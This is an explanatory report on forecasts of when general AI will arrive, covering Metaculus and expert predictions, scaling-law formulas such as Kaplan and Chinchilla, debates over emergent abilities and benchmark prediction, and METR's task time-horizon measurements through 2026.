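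Metaculus also has an older question about a less demanding system, *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020). Its median forecast was April 2027 as of September 2025, June 2028 as of about June 2026, and September 2027 as of about October 2026. From about June to about October 2026, the expected gap between the weaker system and the general one shrank from almost five years to just over three.

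In October, the median forecast on a third question was that the first superintelligent AI would appear 28 months after the weaker system. Adding this to September 2027 gives January 2030, ten months before the date for general AI. Read literally, the forecasts imply that a superintelligence would exist before any AI could assemble a model car and pass the other three tests. Medians do not add exactly, and only 357 people answered the question about superintelligence, so this may not be anyone's view. The mismatch is still a reason not to treat the platform's dates as one consistent forecast.

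### Named individuals

Famous people in AI seldom make precise forecasts and rarely update them, as FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* (2026) points out. The table gives some of the best-known forecasts. Where the speaker gave only a number of years, the table shows the calendar year that implies.

| Person | Said in | What he expected | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sam Altman, OpenAI | January 2025 | AGI, with no definition | Probably by January 2029 |
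| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | January 2025 | AI broadly better than almost all humans at almost everything | 2026 or 2027 |
| Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | January 2025 | AGI | Probably 2028 to 2030 |
| Demis Hassabis | August 2025 | AI with all the cognitive abilities that humans have | Perhaps 2030 to 2035 |
| Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks | 2025 | AI that could stand in for a human worker | About 2035 |
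| Dwarkesh Patel, a podcaster | November 2026 | AI at least as good as the best human experts in every field | By 2030 |
| Paul Christiano, Alignment Research Center | November 2026 | AI much better than humans at almost everything | About a 1/3 chance within a year, if development does not slow |

Altman's forecast is the hardest to check. Like Brockman's remark about GPT-6 Astra, it contains nothing that would show whether he is right.

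Amodei's predicted dates have moved later. A commenter on Todd's *The case for AGI by 2030* noted that Amodei told Patel in 2023 to expect something like AGI in two to three years, and was still saying two to three years about twenty months later. The commenter called this suspicious and compared it with Elon Musk's record on self-driving cars. Hassabis also moved his date at least two years later between January and August 2025, unless he had a less demanding system in mind in January.

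LeCun has moved in the opposite direction. According to 80,000 Hours, he and the psychologist Gary Marcus, another long-standing sceptic, used to think such a system was decades away, if it was possible at all. By 2025 both thought it was about ten years away, a forecast that had once counted as optimistic.

In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) thinks that AI will match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, possibly within months, and that progress in other fields will follow soon afterwards. He had spent a year and a half arguing that models lack basic abilities to learn on the job, and earlier in 2026 he would have put superintelligence at least "the better part of a decade" away. He changed his mind within three months, mainly because AI had advanced so quickly in mathematics.

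In *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), Christiano, who had recently joined OpenAI's board but was speaking for himself, gives superintelligence only a 1/3 chance of arriving within the next year, even if nobody slows down. His forecast therefore should not be summarized as "superintelligence in 2027". It also does not imply a median date. Someone who gives a 1/3 chance to the next year could have a median of 2028, or of 2040 if she thinks present methods will either succeed very soon or stall.

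In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Ege Erdil and Daniel Kokotajlo discuss whether there will be an "intelligence explosion" before 2029, in which AI speeds up its own development until it is more competent than any human expert. Erdil gives this a chance of about 20% and Kokotajlo more than 50%. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040, and Kokotajlo expects superintelligence in 2027. Those dates are for different events, and they suggest a much larger disagreement than the probabilities do. Both agreed that the difference in probability was not huge, and that either figure was high enough to need a plan.

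### The swings of 2025 and 2026

Many of these forecasters revised their dates in the same direction at about the same time. FutureSearch tracked forecasts from 13 named people, Metaculus and itself, using a rough common definition: AI can do most purely cognitive work better, faster and more cheaply than people. It admits that this definition fits some of them only loosely. Between 2023 and early 2025, most moved to earlier dates. During 2025, only one person, Benjamin Todd, moved earlier, while several others moved later. Between January and April 2026, everyone who made a new forecast moved earlier.

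80,000 Hours attributes the optimism of early 2025 to OpenAI's first reasoning models, o1 and o3, which were suddenly much better at mathematics and programming. Many people hoped that training on problems with checkable answers would also make AI better at messier tasks, such as booking a flight or organising an event, but this mostly failed to happen during 2025. Analysts also worked out that more than two-thirds of the reasoning models' improvement came from letting them think for longer. Developers had raised thinking time from almost nothing to a minute or so, but the world didn't have enough chips to keep multiplying it at that rate. Businesses were also finding models less useful than demonstrations had suggested.

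The mood reversed within weeks of that podcast. In early February 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI released new models on the same day, and both said the models had helped develop themselves. Programmers reported that AI was transforming their work. 80,000 Hours thought opinion had probably overshot in 2025 and was probably overshooting again. It could not tell whether progress had sped up or whether models improving at a steady pace had become good enough to be worth using.

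Forecasts moved earlier again in November 2026, after METR, an organisation that tests AI models, spent three months inside Anthropic. METR concluded that Anthropic's progress on well-specified tasks was about twice as fast as a year before, and that most of the speed-up was probably due to AI. Patel and Christiano gave their forecasts that month, and the AI Futures Project also moved its dates earlier. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agreed with the direction of these changes but thought many people were correcting an earlier mistake. The companies had already been describing the acceleration, so METR's report should not have surprised anyone who had been paying attention.

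FutureSearch has a related worry, because in April it felt that it knew which way it would next move its forecast. A forecaster who uses evidence well should not be able to predict this, since if she expects to move to an earlier date, she already has a reason to move now. If that feeling is common, published dates may be lagging behind what forecasters already suspect.

The swings are small compared with the uncertainty that forecasters report. The Metaculus median moved by less than three years between June and October 2026, while the middle half of the June forecast covered more than twelve years. A date as early as 2030 already had a substantial chance in the June forecast.

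### Why the dates differ by decades

When LEAP asked its experts about AGI in spring 2026, their overall median forecast was about 2057, while the Metaculus forecast was about 2033. Both groups had access to the same public information.

Part of the gap comes from definitions, since a system could pass the four Metaculus tests years before most of LEAP's panel agreed that it was AGI. Differing definitions also make individuals' forecasts hard to compare. Mowshowitz lists several events that people have in mind when they talk about AI timelines, including the first system with some ability, the first large effect on the physical world, and the point when human decisions can no longer change the outcome. He thinks that superintelligence will follow quickly once AI can take over AI research, so the choice of milestone affects his forecast less than it would if he expected a long delay between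 milestones.

Forecasts also depend on who makes them. 80,000 Hours suspects that Metaculus forecasters are unusually interested in AI. It also compares two groups of superforecasters who used roughly the same definition of AGI as Metaculus. In 2022, a group chosen for its record on political questions gave AGI a 25% chance of arriving by about 2047. In 2023, a team called Samotsvety, which had studied AI much more closely, gave it about a 28% chance by 2030. ChatGPT's release between the two forecasts may explain some of the difference. The rest could be because studying AI makes people better informed about it, or because people who already believe in rapid progress are more likely to study it.

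Profession seems to matter much less. In LEAP's first three waves, the institute compared computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy experts on questions about AI progress. Of the 408 comparisons, 32 (7.8%) showed a statistically significant difference, when chance alone would produce about 5%. Economists were not noticeably more sceptical than people in the industry. Experts disagree widely, mostly within each profession. LEAP asked how likely AI was, by 2040, to give substantial help in solving a Millennium Prize Problem, one of a short list of famous open problems in mathematics. The most confident quarter of the experts put the chance at 81% or more, and the least confident quarter at 30% or less.

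Company leaders need to raise money, which gives them a reason to name early dates, although Todd found that their recent short-term forecasts were only slightly too optimistic. Forecasters on panels and platforms benefit less from giving a particular answer, but being wrong about 2050 would also do them little harm. Metaculus will keep its question open until 2199 if nothing settles it sooner.

The remaining disagreement is over how much weight to give the latest trend. Suppose AI is now progressing at twice its old pace, and human-level AI is either 12 or 40 years away at the old pace. The time left depends on how fast AI progresses after this year.

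| After one year at double pace, progress | 12 years away at the old pace | 40 years away at the old pace |
|---|---|---|
| Returns to the old pace | 11 years | 39 years |
| Stays at double the old pace | 6 years | 20 years |
| Keeps doubling every year | Under 3 years | Under 5 years |

People who disagree about the distance will give dates 28 years apart if progress returns to its old pace, but less than two years apart if it keeps doubling. Patel's forecast assumes something like the bottom row, because he expects automated research to produce many years of progress in one. A forecaster who thinks the recent speed-up is temporary can accept METR's measurement and still give a date in the 2060s. Progress in the first year is the same in all three rows, so a single year's measurement cannot show which row is right.

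## Scaling experiments and what they predict about the next model

Scaling experiments are the most direct attempt to find evidence that more compute will make the next model far better than the last. Researchers train many small models that differ only in size, amount of text or compute, measure how well each predicts text outside its training data, and fit a curve to the results. They then extend the curve to a model that would be too expensive to build as a trial.

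The curve shows the model's loss. A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives every possible next token a probability. If it gave probability p to the token that actually came next, its loss on that token is −ln p, and researchers average this over a large sample of text. A lower loss means better predictions. A model that always gave the right token a probability of 50% would have a loss of 0.69, and one that always gave it 10% would have a loss of 2.30.

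### The two main formulas

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained models with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) on between 22 million and 23 billion tokens of web pages. When only one input was holding a model back, its loss followed a power law in that input, which means that each doubling of the input cut the loss by the same percentage:

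L(N) = (8.8 × 10¹³ / N)^0.076

L(D) = (5.4 × 10¹³ / D)^0.095

L(C) = (3.1 × 10⁸ / C)^0.050

N is the number of parameters, excluding those that only encode the vocabulary. D is the number of training tokens, and C is compute in units of 8.64 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. Doubling the parameters lowers the loss by 5%, and increasing compute tenfold lowers it by 11%. The model's shape had little effect on the loss, even when the ratio of width to depth varied fortyfold.

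Kaplan and colleagues advised developers to spend extra compute mostly on larger models. With ten times the compute, a developer would use about 5.5 times as many parameters but only 1.8 times as much text. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) trained more than 400 models of up to 16 billion parameters and concluded that parameters and text should instead grow equally, by a factor of about 3.2 each. The results differ partly because the earlier team used the same learning-rate schedule (the plan for how strongly each batch of text adjusts the model) for short and long runs, which made training on less text look worse than it had to be.

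Hoffmann and colleagues tested their advice by training a model called Chinchilla. It used the same compute as Gopher, an earlier model with 280 billion parameters, but had a quarter as many parameters and was trained on more than four times as much text. Chinchilla scored 67.5% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, over seven points higher than Gopher.

Their formula for the loss combines both inputs:

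L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the loss that would remain with an unlimited model and unlimited text, because nobody can predict the next word of a text with certainty. A/N^α is the penalty for the model's limited size, and B/D^β is the penalty for its limited training text. A and B set the size of the penalties, while α and β determine how fast they shrink as N and D grow.

| Fit | E | A | α | B | β |
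|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues | 1.69 | 406.4 | 0.34 | 410.7 | 0.28 |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | 1.82 | 482.0 | 0.35 | 2,085.4 | 0.37 |

The second row is a correction from *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024), which recovered the results of 240 training runs from the colours of the dots in a published chart and found that the original constants did not fit them. The fitting software had stopped too early, as a lead author on the 2022 paper later confirmed, and rounding β from 0.2849 to 0.28 had worsened the fit. The original constants implied that a developer should use about 70 tokens per parameter, although Chinchilla itself used 20. The corrected constants imply about 20, so the 2022 paper's practical advice still holds.

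### Ten times the compute

Chinchilla is a convenient starting point, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens. Training takes roughly 6 × N × D operations, or 5.9 × 10²³ FLOP. With the corrected constants before rounding, the predicted loss is

L = 1.8172 + 482.01/(7 × 10¹⁰)^0.3478 + 2085.43/(1.4 × 10¹²)^0.3658

= 1.8172 + 0.0815 + 0.0752 = 1.9739

With ten times the compute, the best split multiplies the parameters by 10^(β/(α+β)), or 3.26, and the tokens by 3.07. Each of the two penalties then shrinks by about a third. The last column of the table shows the typical probability for the right token, calculated from the loss as a geometric mean, e^−L.

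| Compute | Parameters | Tokens | Loss | Probability of the right token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.9 × 10²³ FLOP | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 1.974 | 13.9% |
| Ten times as much | 228 billion | 4.3 trillion | 1.921 | 14.6% |
| A hundred times as much | 742 billion | 13.2 trillion | 1.886 | 15.2% |
| Unlimited | Unlimited | Unlimited | 1.817 | 16.2% |

Ten times the compute lowers the loss by 2.7%. A hundred times the compute, about the usual step between whole-number GPT generations before GPT-5, lowers it by 4.4%. These reductions look small partly because most of the loss is E, which no amount of training removes. A tenfold increase removes a third of the rest. The size of that remainder is uncertain, since Chinchilla's loss is 0.16 above E with the corrected constants and 0.23 above it with the original ones.

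Neither percentage shows what the larger model could do. It could lower its loss by 0.053 by giving the right token a probability 5% higher everywhere, or about 200 times higher at one place in a hundred with no change elsewhere. Users might not notice the first improvement, but the second would be a new ability if those places are the decisive steps in proofs and long calculations. So a sceptic who points to the flattening curve and an enthusiast who expects a leap can both accept the formula while disagreeing about how much ability a given fall in loss adds.

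### What OpenAI predicted about GPT-4

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) contains the best-known advance prediction of this kind. OpenAI trained small models by the same method as GPT-4, each with at most a ten-thousandth of its compute, and fitted L(C) = aC^b + c to the results, where L is the final loss, C is the training compute and c is the floor. Shortly after GPT-4's run began, and without using any results from it, OpenAI predicted the model's final loss on its own computer code that was not in the training data. The prediction was very close, although the report gives no figure for the error.

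OpenAI also predicted an ability. HumanEval is a benchmark in which a model writes short Python functions and automatic tests check them. From models with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute, OpenAI extended the curve

−mean of log(pass rate) = α × C^−k

where α and k are fitted constants. It recorded its predictions before training ended. It left out the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by how well smaller models did on them. The prediction for the third-easiest group was very accurate and those for four others were almost as good, but GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest group.

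OpenAI could use this method only on problems that every small model solved at least once in many attempts, because the logarithm of a pass rate of zero is undefined. It could therefore predict how much more reliably GPT-4 would solve problems that the smaller models occasionally solved, but not whether GPT-4 would solve problems they never had.

Some results did not follow the trend of the smaller models. In a task called Hindsight Neglect, a model must judge from the odds whether a bet was sensible, even when a good bet lost or a bad one won. Earlier models had become worse at this as they grew, but GPT-4 reversed the decline. OpenAI published no forecast for GPT-4's widely reported results on professional exams. On a simulated bar exam, for example, GPT-3.5 had scored around the bottom 10% of candidates and GPT-4 scored around the top 10%.

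OpenAI released its predictions and results together, so readers have to take its word that the predictions came first. An open project called Delphi has since provided a better-documented case. According to marin-community's *delphi-3e20-6.7Bparams-7Btokens*, the page for one of its models, the team registered a forecast for a run of 10²³ FLOP, about a third of GPT-3's compute. The forecast used 300 times less compute than the run and came within 0.2% of the final loss. On the curve in the worked example, an error of that size corresponds to a difference of about 15% in compute, so the loss can measure very precisely how well a training run has gone.

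Small experiments give this precision only when done with great care. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, varied how many combinations of training settings they tried at each model size. They found no usable scaling law with 4 or 16 combinations, a rough one with 64, and an accurate one only with 256. Small models are much more sensitive to their settings than large ones, so a curve fitted to badly tuned small runs can wrongly predict the result of the large run.

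### Abrupt gains

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) collected dozens of cases in which models suddenly gained an ability while their loss fell smoothly. They call an ability emergent if large models have it and smaller ones lack it. In a typical graph, models do no better than random guessing over several orders of magnitude of compute and then improve sharply.

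| Ability | Model | Compute at which it appeared |
|---|---|---|
| Adding and subtracting three-digit numbers | GPT-3 | 2.3 × 10²² FLOP |
| Solving maths word problems better by writing out the steps | LaMDA | 1.3 × 10²³ FLOP |
| Beating chance on the MMLU exam | GPT-3 | 3.1 × 10²³ FLOP |
| Telling whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences | PaLM | 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP |

The last case shows that a model's failure can be weak evidence of a flaw in its design. GPT-3 did no better than chance on the test, and its developers suspected that its basic design or training objective was at fault. Google's PaLM then passed with the same general design and about eight times the compute. The compute threshold for an ability also varies between models. LaMDA needed roughly five times as much compute as GPT-3 before its arithmetic improved sharply, and Wei and colleagues expected better training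 data to lower the thresholds.

A year later, *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argued that most of these jumps come from how researchers score the answers. If a model gets each token right with probability p, and its errors are independent, it gets all n tokens of an answer right with probability p^n. The table applies this to a ten-digit sum with one token per digit.

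| Chance of getting each digit right | Average number of wrong digits | Chance of a fully correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | 0.1% |
| 70% | 3 | 2.8% |
| 90% | 1 | 35% |
| 97% | 0.3 | 74% |

The number of wrong digits falls steadily. Under all-or-nothing scoring, the same models appear to learn nothing for a long time and then suddenly learn to add. (Errors are not really independent, as Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge, but the approximation reproduces the published graphs quite well.)

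"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" used the GPT-3 family's arithmetic to test whether sudden jumps in ability come from the scoring method. Counting wrong digits instead of wrong answers replaced the jump with smooth improvement. Under the strict scoring, but with many more questions, even the small models did slightly better than chance. In BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests, over 92% of the reported emergent abilities appeared under two kinds of scoring, one that requires an exact match and one that gives credit only if the model rates the correct option highest. The Delphi models show the same pattern. Below about 10²¹ FLOP, their benchmark accuracy stays near chance, while the probabilities they give to the right answers improve smoothly.

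The objection weakens the idea that models change abruptly inside, but the jumps still matter. A bank that needs correct totals can't use a sum with one wrong digit, so for the bank the ability does arrive within a narrow range of compute. The objection helps a forecaster only if she can measure the underlying probabilities on small models and knows how many steps have to go right. She can do this for addition, but not for a month of work as a company's accountant, because nobody has a list of correct tokens to check that work against.

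Wei and colleagues had made a similar measurement on six tasks. The loss on the correct answers improved while the scores stayed flat, but this did not let them predict where the scores would rise sharply. Later researchers also found that some gains stay abrupt even when the scoring method is changed.

*Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024) identifies a further complication with multiple-choice tests. A model that gives the right answer a 30% probability will choose it if the wrong answers get 25%, 25% and 20%, but not if they get 40%, 20% and 10%. A forecaster therefore has to predict how probability moves among the wrong answers as well as how much goes to the right one.

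### Predicting benchmark scores

Several groups have tried to predict benchmark scores directly, since users care about what a model can do. The usual method fits one curve from compute to loss and another from loss to score. Epoch AI's *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?* (2023) used data from 36 models with 11 different designs. It tested the method by fitting the curves without the largest models' results, then comparing the predictions with those results. The errors were moderate for averages over many tasks and, in the version published by Owen (2024), three times as large for single tasks.

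Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, skip the loss and go straight from compute to score, since an error in the first curve carries over into the second. Their formula, for a share Q of correct answers, is almost the same as the one OpenAI used for GPT-4's coding:

−log Q = A/C^α

Researchers at Apple trained all the models themselves, at sizes up to 17 billion parameters. For multiple-choice tests, they first rescaled the score so that guessing counts as zero.

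| Prediction | Increase in compute | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| Average over the tasks in BIG-Bench Hard (Owen) | 10 times | 6 points |
| Single BIG-Bench tasks (Owen) | 10 times | 18 points |
| Twelve benchmarks (Krajewski and colleagues) | Up to 6.7 times | 2 points |
| The easiest of the twelve to predict, on science questions | Up to 6.7 times | 0.5 points |
| The hardest of the twelve to predict, on school mathematics | Up to 6.7 times | 5.6 points |

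The smaller errors are probably due in large part to the controlled conditions. Krajewski and colleagues used one recipe and one mixture of data for the whole series and extrapolated less far, while Owen combined models from different developers. Krajewski's team also left out results less than five points above chance, because these were too noisy to fit. Epoch AI had found the same limit two years earlier, when its method could predict further progress on a benchmark only after models had made some.

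*Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) is much more pessimistic. It re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found smooth, predictable improvement on only 18 (39%). On the others, scores rose and then fell, jumped suddenly, got worse with scale, or showed no clear pattern. Small changes to an experiment could also change the result. On a test of common sense, one team's models improved steadily while another's scores rose and fell, although the two experiments differed only in details such as the number of answer options.

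The disagreement is partly about what counts as predictable. Lourie, Hu and Cho required benchmark performance to have a straight-line relationship with a simple transformation of the loss, so they counted an S-shaped rise as irregular. Krajewski and colleagues chose a formula that can produce an S-shape and applied it to twelve popular benchmarks. Both results can be right, and together they suggest that a forecaster should trust a curve only for a benchmark on which someone has already checked it.

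Some recent work abandons simple formulas. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) describes a neural network that learned from the training histories of openly available models. It predicts a model's later scores on a task from its earlier scores and its losses on individual tokens. Its average error on 66 tasks was 2.0 points, compared with 3.6 for a standard S-curve, and it also worked on model families absent from its training data. This improvement helps developers predict how a training run will end, but the network still learns from the kinds of tasks and models that already exist.

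### Reinforcement learning and time to answer

All these curves describe pretraining, and researchers know much less about how the benefits of reinforcement learning grow with compute. As late as October 2026, *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* reported few earlier works on the subject. Its experiments suggest that the best model size, batch size and learning rate follow power laws in training compute. If so, developers could at least use small runs to plan large ones.

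Researchers usually track the pass rate in reinforcement learning, the share of problems that the model solves. This is closer to an ability than the loss is, but it cannot rise above 100%. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) therefore uses an S-shaped curve, which a later paper writes as

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R₀ is the pass rate at the start and A is the ceiling. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half its total gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises. In the 2025 experiments, curves fitted to the early part of a run closely matched its final result. Some training methods that looked better on a small compute budget had worse prospects on a large one, so a developer who picked the method that led early could choose the wrong one.

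The ceiling is hard to find in practice. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) notes that the curve typically flattens only at a late stage that most researchers cannot afford to reach. Several groups instead fit a straight line, in which each tenfold increase in compute adds the same number of points. Both kinds of curve fit the measured part of a run almost perfectly, so a good fit does little to locate the ceiling. Suppose, for illustration, that the pass rate starts at 20%, with a ceiling of 60%, a midpoint at 100 units of compute and B = 1.

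| Units of compute | S-shaped curve | Straight line through the first three points |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 23.6% | 23.6% |
| 100 | 40.0% | 40.0% |
| 1,000 | 56.4% | 56.4% |
| 10,000 | 59.6% | 72.7% |

A researcher with only the first three points could not tell the curves apart, though progress nearly stops on one and continues at full speed on the other. In the paper's experiments, predictions in mathematics were highly reliable up to twice the measured compute, while those in coding and planning were less reliable. Doubling compute is far less than the tenfold and hundredfold increases people have in mind when they talk about a new generation.

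Developers can also use compute after training, when the model answers, most simply by letting it try several times. A model that solves a problem on 5% of its attempts has a 64% chance of solving it at least once in 20, if the attempts are independent. Krajewski and colleagues found that, for programming problems, the negative logarithm of the share solved at least once falls as a power law in the number of attempts, and that it falls faster for models with more training compute. Extra training and extra attempts therefore reinforce each other. When they extended the formula to larger models and more attempts than they had fitted, the average error was 2.8 points.

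This way of counting assumes that something can pick out the correct attempt. Automatic tests can do that for a Python function but not for a business plan, so the user would have to judge all 20 plans. The result also doesn't apply directly to reasoning models, which usually use their extra compute on one long attempt.

### What a developer can say in advance

How much a developer can predict about a large model depends mostly on how differently it builds that model from its smaller ones. If it keeps the method and training data the same, it can predict the loss of a much larger model very closely. It can also predict average scores on familiar benchmarks to within several points after a tenfold increase in compute, if its small models already do better than chance. On a single task, a prediction error of 18 points could determine whether a product is reliable enough to be useful.

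Changing the training data weakens the prediction. Lourie, Cho and colleagues rely on an earlier finding that models with the same loss have the same abilities, even if they differ in size or design, as long as they were trained on the same data. If the developer adds a lot of computer code to the training data, a given loss no longer corresponds to the same abilities, and the developer has to measure the relationship again.

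Predictions based on pretraining compute also depend on post-training. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) uses about 7,000 benchmark results to estimate the best scores developers can get with a given amount of pretraining compute and the post-training methods of the time. The researchers estimated these limits from older models and checked them against newer ones. The limits were fairly stable except in mathematical reasoning, where newer models kept exceeding them. A forecast from pretraining compute alone would have been too low in mathematics, where reasoning models had brought sudden gains.

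Outsiders are in an even weaker position because they lack the small models and the details of the method, and they often have to guess the compute. Those who extrapolated the GPT series to about 10²⁷ FLOP for GPT-5 got the compute wrong, so even with a perfect scaling law they would have forecast the performance of a model that OpenAI did not build.

These formulas don't include the point at which a model matches people, so anyone using them to forecast human-level AI has to add it. In 2023, Epoch AI did this for one benchmark, BIG-Bench, where it put human performance at 80%. It estimated that models would pass that score at around 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, with about a 90% chance of doing so by 5 × 10²⁶. These figures assume that developers split compute optimally between model size and data. The estimate can be checked because it includes a test, a score and an amount of compute. To turn it into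 a date, a forecaster would also need to know how fast compute will grow. For that to be the date of human-level AI, she would have to believe that a model that matches people on BIG-Bench can also do their jobs.

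## Capability measured over time

Forecasters can avoid guessing about compute by plotting the measured capability of the best models against their release dates and fitting a line. If capability has grown at a steady rate, they can extend the line to whatever level they think matters. The two best-known measures that span several generations of models are METR's time horizon, based on the length of the tasks a model can do, and the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score.

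### How METR measures a time horizon

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* uses tasks mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, each with full instructions and an automatic check of the result. METR pays skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to do the tasks as fast as they can with the same instructions and tools as the AI. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times of those who succeed, so a task that takes one person two hours and another eight counts as four hours long. Where METR has no reliable times, it uses an expert's estimate or the time someone took while checking the task for errors.

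The model then attempts the same tasks through a scaffold, software that lets it run commands and receive the results. METR adjusts the set-up on a small separate group of tasks and runs the model six times on each main task (about eight times in the original work, according to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*).

Finally, METR fits a logistic curve to the successes and failures, using the logarithm of task length. The predicted chance of success on a task that takes a person time t is

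P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where h is the 50% time horizon and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is exactly 50%. The 80% horizon is the length at which the same curve passes through 80%.

Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* gives its 80% horizon as about one hour. Together they imply a β of about 0.56, which determines the rest of the curve.

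| Human time for the task | Predicted chance of success |
|---|---|
| 11 seconds | 99% |
| 1 hour | 80% |
| 4 hours | 65% |
| 12 hours | 50% |
| 40 hours (a working week) | 34% |
| 167 hours (a working month) | 19% |

The rows at both ends extrapolate the curve well beyond the tasks used to test it. METR does not publish a 99% horizon because estimating one would require many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could change the estimate.

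A 12-hour horizon describes the difficulty of the task, though people often take it to mean that the model can work alone for 12 hours. Models usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than a person. A model does not have an even chance on every task at its horizon. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. METR requires a task to be coherent, so a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems do not count as a 1,000-hour task.

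### Growth since 2019

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, a January 2026 revision, gives the values below from GPT-4 to Claude Opus 4.5. The two oldest values come from METR's original analysis, as listed by Epoch AI.

| Model | Release | 50% time horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 2019 | 2 seconds | 0 to 8 seconds |
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | 9 seconds | 4 to 15 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
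| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 0.5 to 1.8 hours |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview, early version | April 2026 | At least 16 hours | 8.5 to 55 hours |

The figure for Opus 4.6 comes from Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), and the figure for Mythos comes from Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. In March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in its curve fitting, so its current values for the earlier models may differ slightly from those in the table.

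From 2019 to 2025, the horizon of the best models doubled about every 196 days. Since 2023 it has doubled about every 131 days, with a confidence interval of 107 to 161 days, and since 2024 about every 89 days.

The choice of tasks affects these rates. When METR enlarged its collection from 170 tasks to 228, its estimate for GPT-4 fell by 35% and its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%. The doubling time since 2023 dropped from 165 days to 131, mostly because the tasks had changed. METR thinks the new tasks have a slightly different mix of difficulty and considers the larger collection better overall.

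Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found a different problem in the data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. Tasks that take people 30 minutes are barely harder for AI than tasks that take two minutes, although METR assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Outside that range, the assumption roughly holds. A model can therefore go from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one with much less improvement than it needs to go from 30 minutes to five hours.

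Between GPT-4's release and October 2024, the best models crossed the easy stretch, and a new version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet reached a horizon of about 30 minutes at the end of that period. Some of the growth in those months was therefore less impressive than it looked. The easy stretch can't explain the later growth, because the horizon then rose from 30 minutes to about 12 hours in 15 months, doubling about every 100 days.

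### From twelve hours to a working month

Many forecasters extend the trend to a task that takes a person a working month, about 167 hours. Starting from 12 hours in February 2026, the horizon would have to double about 3.8 times to get there. It would do so by June 2027 if each doubling takes 131 days, or by February 2028 if each takes 196 days.

The table repeats the calculation for other starting points and for the fastest of the three doubling times.

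| Opus 4.6's horizon in February 2026 | 89 days per doubling | 131 days | 196 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 hours, 50% success | January 2027 | June 2027 | February 2028 |
| 5.3 hours, the low end of the interval | April 2027 | November 2027 | October 2028 |
| 66 hours, the high end of the interval | June 2026 | July 2026 | October 2026 |
| 1 hour, 80% success | November 2027 | September 2028 | January 2030 |

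Requiring 80% success instead of 50% delays the forecast date for month-long tasks by ten months to two years. METR says the 50% and 80% time horizons have followed very similar trends, so the same doubling times should apply to both.

By November 2026, a newer result was available to compare with the extrapolation. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) presents METR's updated measurements, which include tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than those in the earlier collection. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that recent models including GPT-6 Astra can do tasks that would take a person about a working week, and that the horizon is doubling every 3.6 months.

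If a working week is 40 hours, this result agrees closely with the earlier trend. A horizon of 12 hours in early February that doubles every 131 days reaches 36 hours by early September, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. The result also makes the 66-hour row very unlikely, because in that row the horizon would have passed a month by October. If the horizon was 40 hours in September 2026 and doubles every 3.6 months, it will reach a working month around April 2027.

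### The shortage of long tasks

METR's January collection had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, but METR had measured human times for only five of them and estimated the rest. Metavert adds that only five of the 228 tasks take people 16 hours or longer, so the figure for Mythos depends on very few results. METR has marked every measurement above 16 hours from that collection as unreliable, and its *February 2026 progress report* (2026) had already called the collection "nearly saturated". Cotra, who works at METR, does not take the 12-hour figure for Opus 4.6 literally either.

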